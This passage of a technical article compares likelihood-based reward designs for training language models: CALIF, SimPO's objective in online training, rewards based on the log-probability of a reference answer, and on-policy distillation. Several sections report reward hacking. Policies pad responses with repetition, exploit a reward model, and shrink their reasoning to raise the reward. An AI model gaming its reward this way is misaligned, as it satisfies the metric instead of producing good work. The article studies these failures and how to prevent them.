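| CALIF without lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The direct bonus raised likelihood, but quality fell even lower than with the constraint reward alone. The responses became long and repetitive, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177.

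Repetition is an easy form of the padding described earlier, because a language model assigns high probability to the next repetition of a phrase that has already appeared several times. Appending 1,192 tokens with a log-probability of −0.35 each to a 485-token response that averages −1.50 per token would raise the average to about −0.68. Rewarding the summed log-probability instead would remove this incentive but encourage very short responses.

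The bonus had this effect even though it was small. At the two average log-likelihoods in the table, it adds about 0.02 and 0.05 to the reward, while satisfying every constraint adds 1. The training algorithm may explain why. Yoon and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and, in its standard form, divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When all the responses satisfy the same constraints, the bonus alone determines which ones training reinforces, and the division magnifies even tiny differences in the bonus.

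### CALIF: likelihood as a range

CALIF uses likelihood to define an acceptable range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. Yoon and colleagues compute the average log-likelihood of both responses given the request alone. The response to the constrained request normally has the lower value, which becomes the lower limit, and the other response sets the upper limit. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

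- Below the range, it earns only the constraint reward.
- Inside the range, it earns the constraint reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the range, it earns nothing.

A response inside the range earns no extra reward for becoming more likely, and one that becomes too predictable loses all its reward. As the table shows, responses became short and poor without the lower limit, much as they did with the constraint reward alone. Without the upper limit, they grew longer and quality fell to 3.51.

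Across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised the share of constraints satisfied from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. The constraint reward alone raised the share to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint reward alone did so in 14.

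A stronger KL penalty could not replace the range. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's original quality, the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, barely more than before training. Rewards from a judge model produced higher quality ratings than CALIF in three of four comparisons, though the judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF satisfied more constraints in all four and needed no judge.

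The upper limit probably also penalises some good responses, because it comes from a single sampled answer and another answer sampled the same way would exceed it half the time. A slightly wider range raised the share of constraints satisfied from 28.8% to 30.7% with no loss of quality.

### SimPO's objective in online training

SimPO's use of likelihood as a reward can be derived from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, if one sets aside its margin and division by length. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the same objective works when the policy generates new responses during training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using

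reward = explicit reward − (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Because of the minus sign, the second term rewards *unlikely* text. In theory, this is consistent with SimPO, because the optimal policy still gives high-reward responses a high likelihood. These experiments therefore test the objective behind SimPO rather than a direct reward for likelihood.

Training with an ordinary KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the models began to exploit the explicit reward model at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point, even at half that rate. The bonus doesn't seem to have caused the stability, since the smallest model did about as well without it.

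A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus has no such effect, because it grows as the policy's responses become less probable. With a β of 0.1, a response with an average log-likelihood of −1 gets a bonus of 0.1, and one with an average of −5 gets 0.5, even if the second is nonsense.

Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign, which rewards higher average log-likelihood. The 1-billion-parameter model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.05 or 0.1, and its best win rates were competitive with those from a KL penalty. No setting gave a stable improvement for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Summaries were limited to 53 tokens, which left little room for the repetition that Yoon and colleagues observed with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the differences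 between model sizes.

SimPO is usually trained offline, which avoids some of these problems because the responses are fixed. The policy can't increase its reward by generating a new kind of text, and the labels determine which response should have the higher average log-likelihood per token. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's margin also partly substitutes for the reference model. In a DPO run, they found that the reference model's log-likelihood gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could approximate them.

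This protection is limited because offline training can also over-optimise. When Çağatan and Akgün used SimPO to train the 1-billion-parameter model on the same summaries, the model deteriorated at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ regardless of the margin, but did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### The likelihood of a known answer

A reward can instead use the likelihood of an answer that the policy did not write. The policy reads a question and writes its reasoning, z. The software then appends the known correct answer, a\*, and computes the answer's likelihood given the question and the reasoning. Reasoning earns a high reward if it makes the correct answer likely. The policy can't pad or simplify the answer because it writes only the reasoning.

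*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares two main versions of this reward:

probability reward = π(a\* | x, z)

log-probability reward = log π(a\* | x, z)

The probability reward is the chance that the policy would give exactly the correct answer after a given chain of reasoning. On average, it equals the reward from sampling an answer and giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but it has lower variance.

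Using the log-probability as the reward, instead of the probability, gives much more credit for improving an unlikely answer. Raising the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the probability reward but 4.6 to the log-probability reward. The difference is especially large for long answers. A 200-token answer with an average log-likelihood of −1.29 per token has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so the probability reward is practically zero whatever the reasoning. Raising the average to −1.19 would still add 20 to the log-probability reward.

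The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. The next table covers two sets of short-answer mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy when the model always picks the most probable token, followed by accuracy when it samples tokens at temperature 1.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17% / 11% | 43% / 41% | 44% / 41% | 43% / 35% |
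| Qwen, MATH | 21% / 17% | 56% / 55% | 56% / 53% | 57% / 44% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10% / 5% | 29% / 29% | 32% / 28% | 32% / 18% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14% / 11% | 38% / 39% | 39% / 37% | 38% / 26% |

When the models picked the most probable token, both likelihood rewards matched the right-or-wrong reward or did slightly better. With sampling, models trained with the log-probability reward scored 7 to 13 points lower than those trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the models learned to leave some probability on alternative answers, which sampling sometimes selects. This also gave the correct answers much lower perplexity. For Llama on MATH, it was 2.2 with the log-probability reward, 7.1 with the probability reward and 13.9 with the right-or-wrong reward.

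Results differed for free-form answers. On mathematical proofs, the log-probability reward raised the Llama model's average log-likelihood for the reference proofs from −1.287 to −1.112, while the probability reward left it at −1.286. Results on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, also favoured the log-probability reward. However, ordinary supervised training on the same proofs, without any reasoning, reached −1.113. These tests measured only how well the models predicted the reference answers. Nobody rated the answers the models wrote, so the results don't show whether those answers improved.

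### Why the reasoning shrank

With the log-probability reward, the reasoning became shorter early in training. It later recovered on the mathematics problems with short answers but almost disappeared on free-form tasks. Llama's reasoning on proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting.

As described earlier, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability of the answer among responses to the same prompt. This helps explain the initial drop, since shortening the reasoning was the quickest way to raise the reward.

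The gradient of the log-probability reward also has two parts. One makes useful reasoning more common, and the other directly trains the policy to predict the reference answer, as supervised training does. Once the reasoning disappears, only the second part has much effect, which would explain why the final scores were close to those of supervised training.

The researchers tried to preserve the reasoning with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for short reasoning. Both penalties kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less likely. Before starting reinforcement learning, they also trained a model to predict answers after its own reasoning. Its reasoning stabilised at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still did no better than with supervised training. More training might change this, because in work by Tang and colleagues a related reward beat supervised training on long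 answers after roughly ten times as much training.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) adds feedback on individual tokens to the log-probability reward. It compares each reasoning token's log-probability when the prompt includes the correct answer with its log-probability under the reference model without the answer. Tokens that the answer makes more likely get more credit. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the method averaged 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for both the plain log-probability reward and a right-or-wrong reward. More than half of its lead over the plain log-probability reward came from one small contest set. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, it averaged 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the plain log-probability reward and 34.6% for the right-or-wrong reward. Without strict limits on the token scores, its general-knowledge average fell to 34.3%.

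### Whose text the reward scores

The reward in the reference-answer experiments is based on the likelihood of a reference answer, whereas the direct bonus was based on the likelihood of the policy's own response. With the bonus, the policy could raise its reward by writing more predictable text. Using a separate model to compute the likelihood does not remove this problem.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a student model writes responses and receives a teacher model's log-likelihood for each token as the reward. The update also subtracts the student's log-likelihood, which acts as an entropy bonus. With one teacher, the student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. With another teacher and student, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%, and 99.4% of responses reached the length limit. Severe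 repetition affected 38% of them, although the teacher's own responses had none.

A teacher can give a high score to text that it would almost never write, because it scores each token given everything the student has already written. Suppose that starting to repeat a phrase has a log-likelihood of −7 nats under the teacher, and each later token of the repetition has a log-likelihood of −0.02. Over 1,000 tokens, the average is about −0.03. The teacher is very unlikely to start the loop, but it predicts the rest almost perfectly once the student has started it.

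Cui and colleagues could see the problem before training, when they ranked the student's responses by how much the teacher's log-likelihood per token exceeded the student's. The top responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter in the successful pairing, but were longer, more repetitive and almost never correct in the failed one. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised the failed student's average accuracy on four contests from 10.2% to 13.2%. The likelihood of the policy's own text can therefore be a useful reward, but only while it favours the better responses among those the policy writes.

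Scoring text the model didn't write removes the incentive to make the scored text more predictable. It also doesn't require a question with a known answer. He et al. describe methods that take ordinary documents, let a model reason before the next passage or token, and reward it for predicting what follows.

A reference text is only one of many possible good answers, so its likelihood measures agreement with that text rather than quality in general. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026), the policy writes its own answer, and the reward is the expected probability that the model would produce the reference answer given the one it has just written. A correct answer in different words can then earn partial credit, whereas an exact-match check would give it none.
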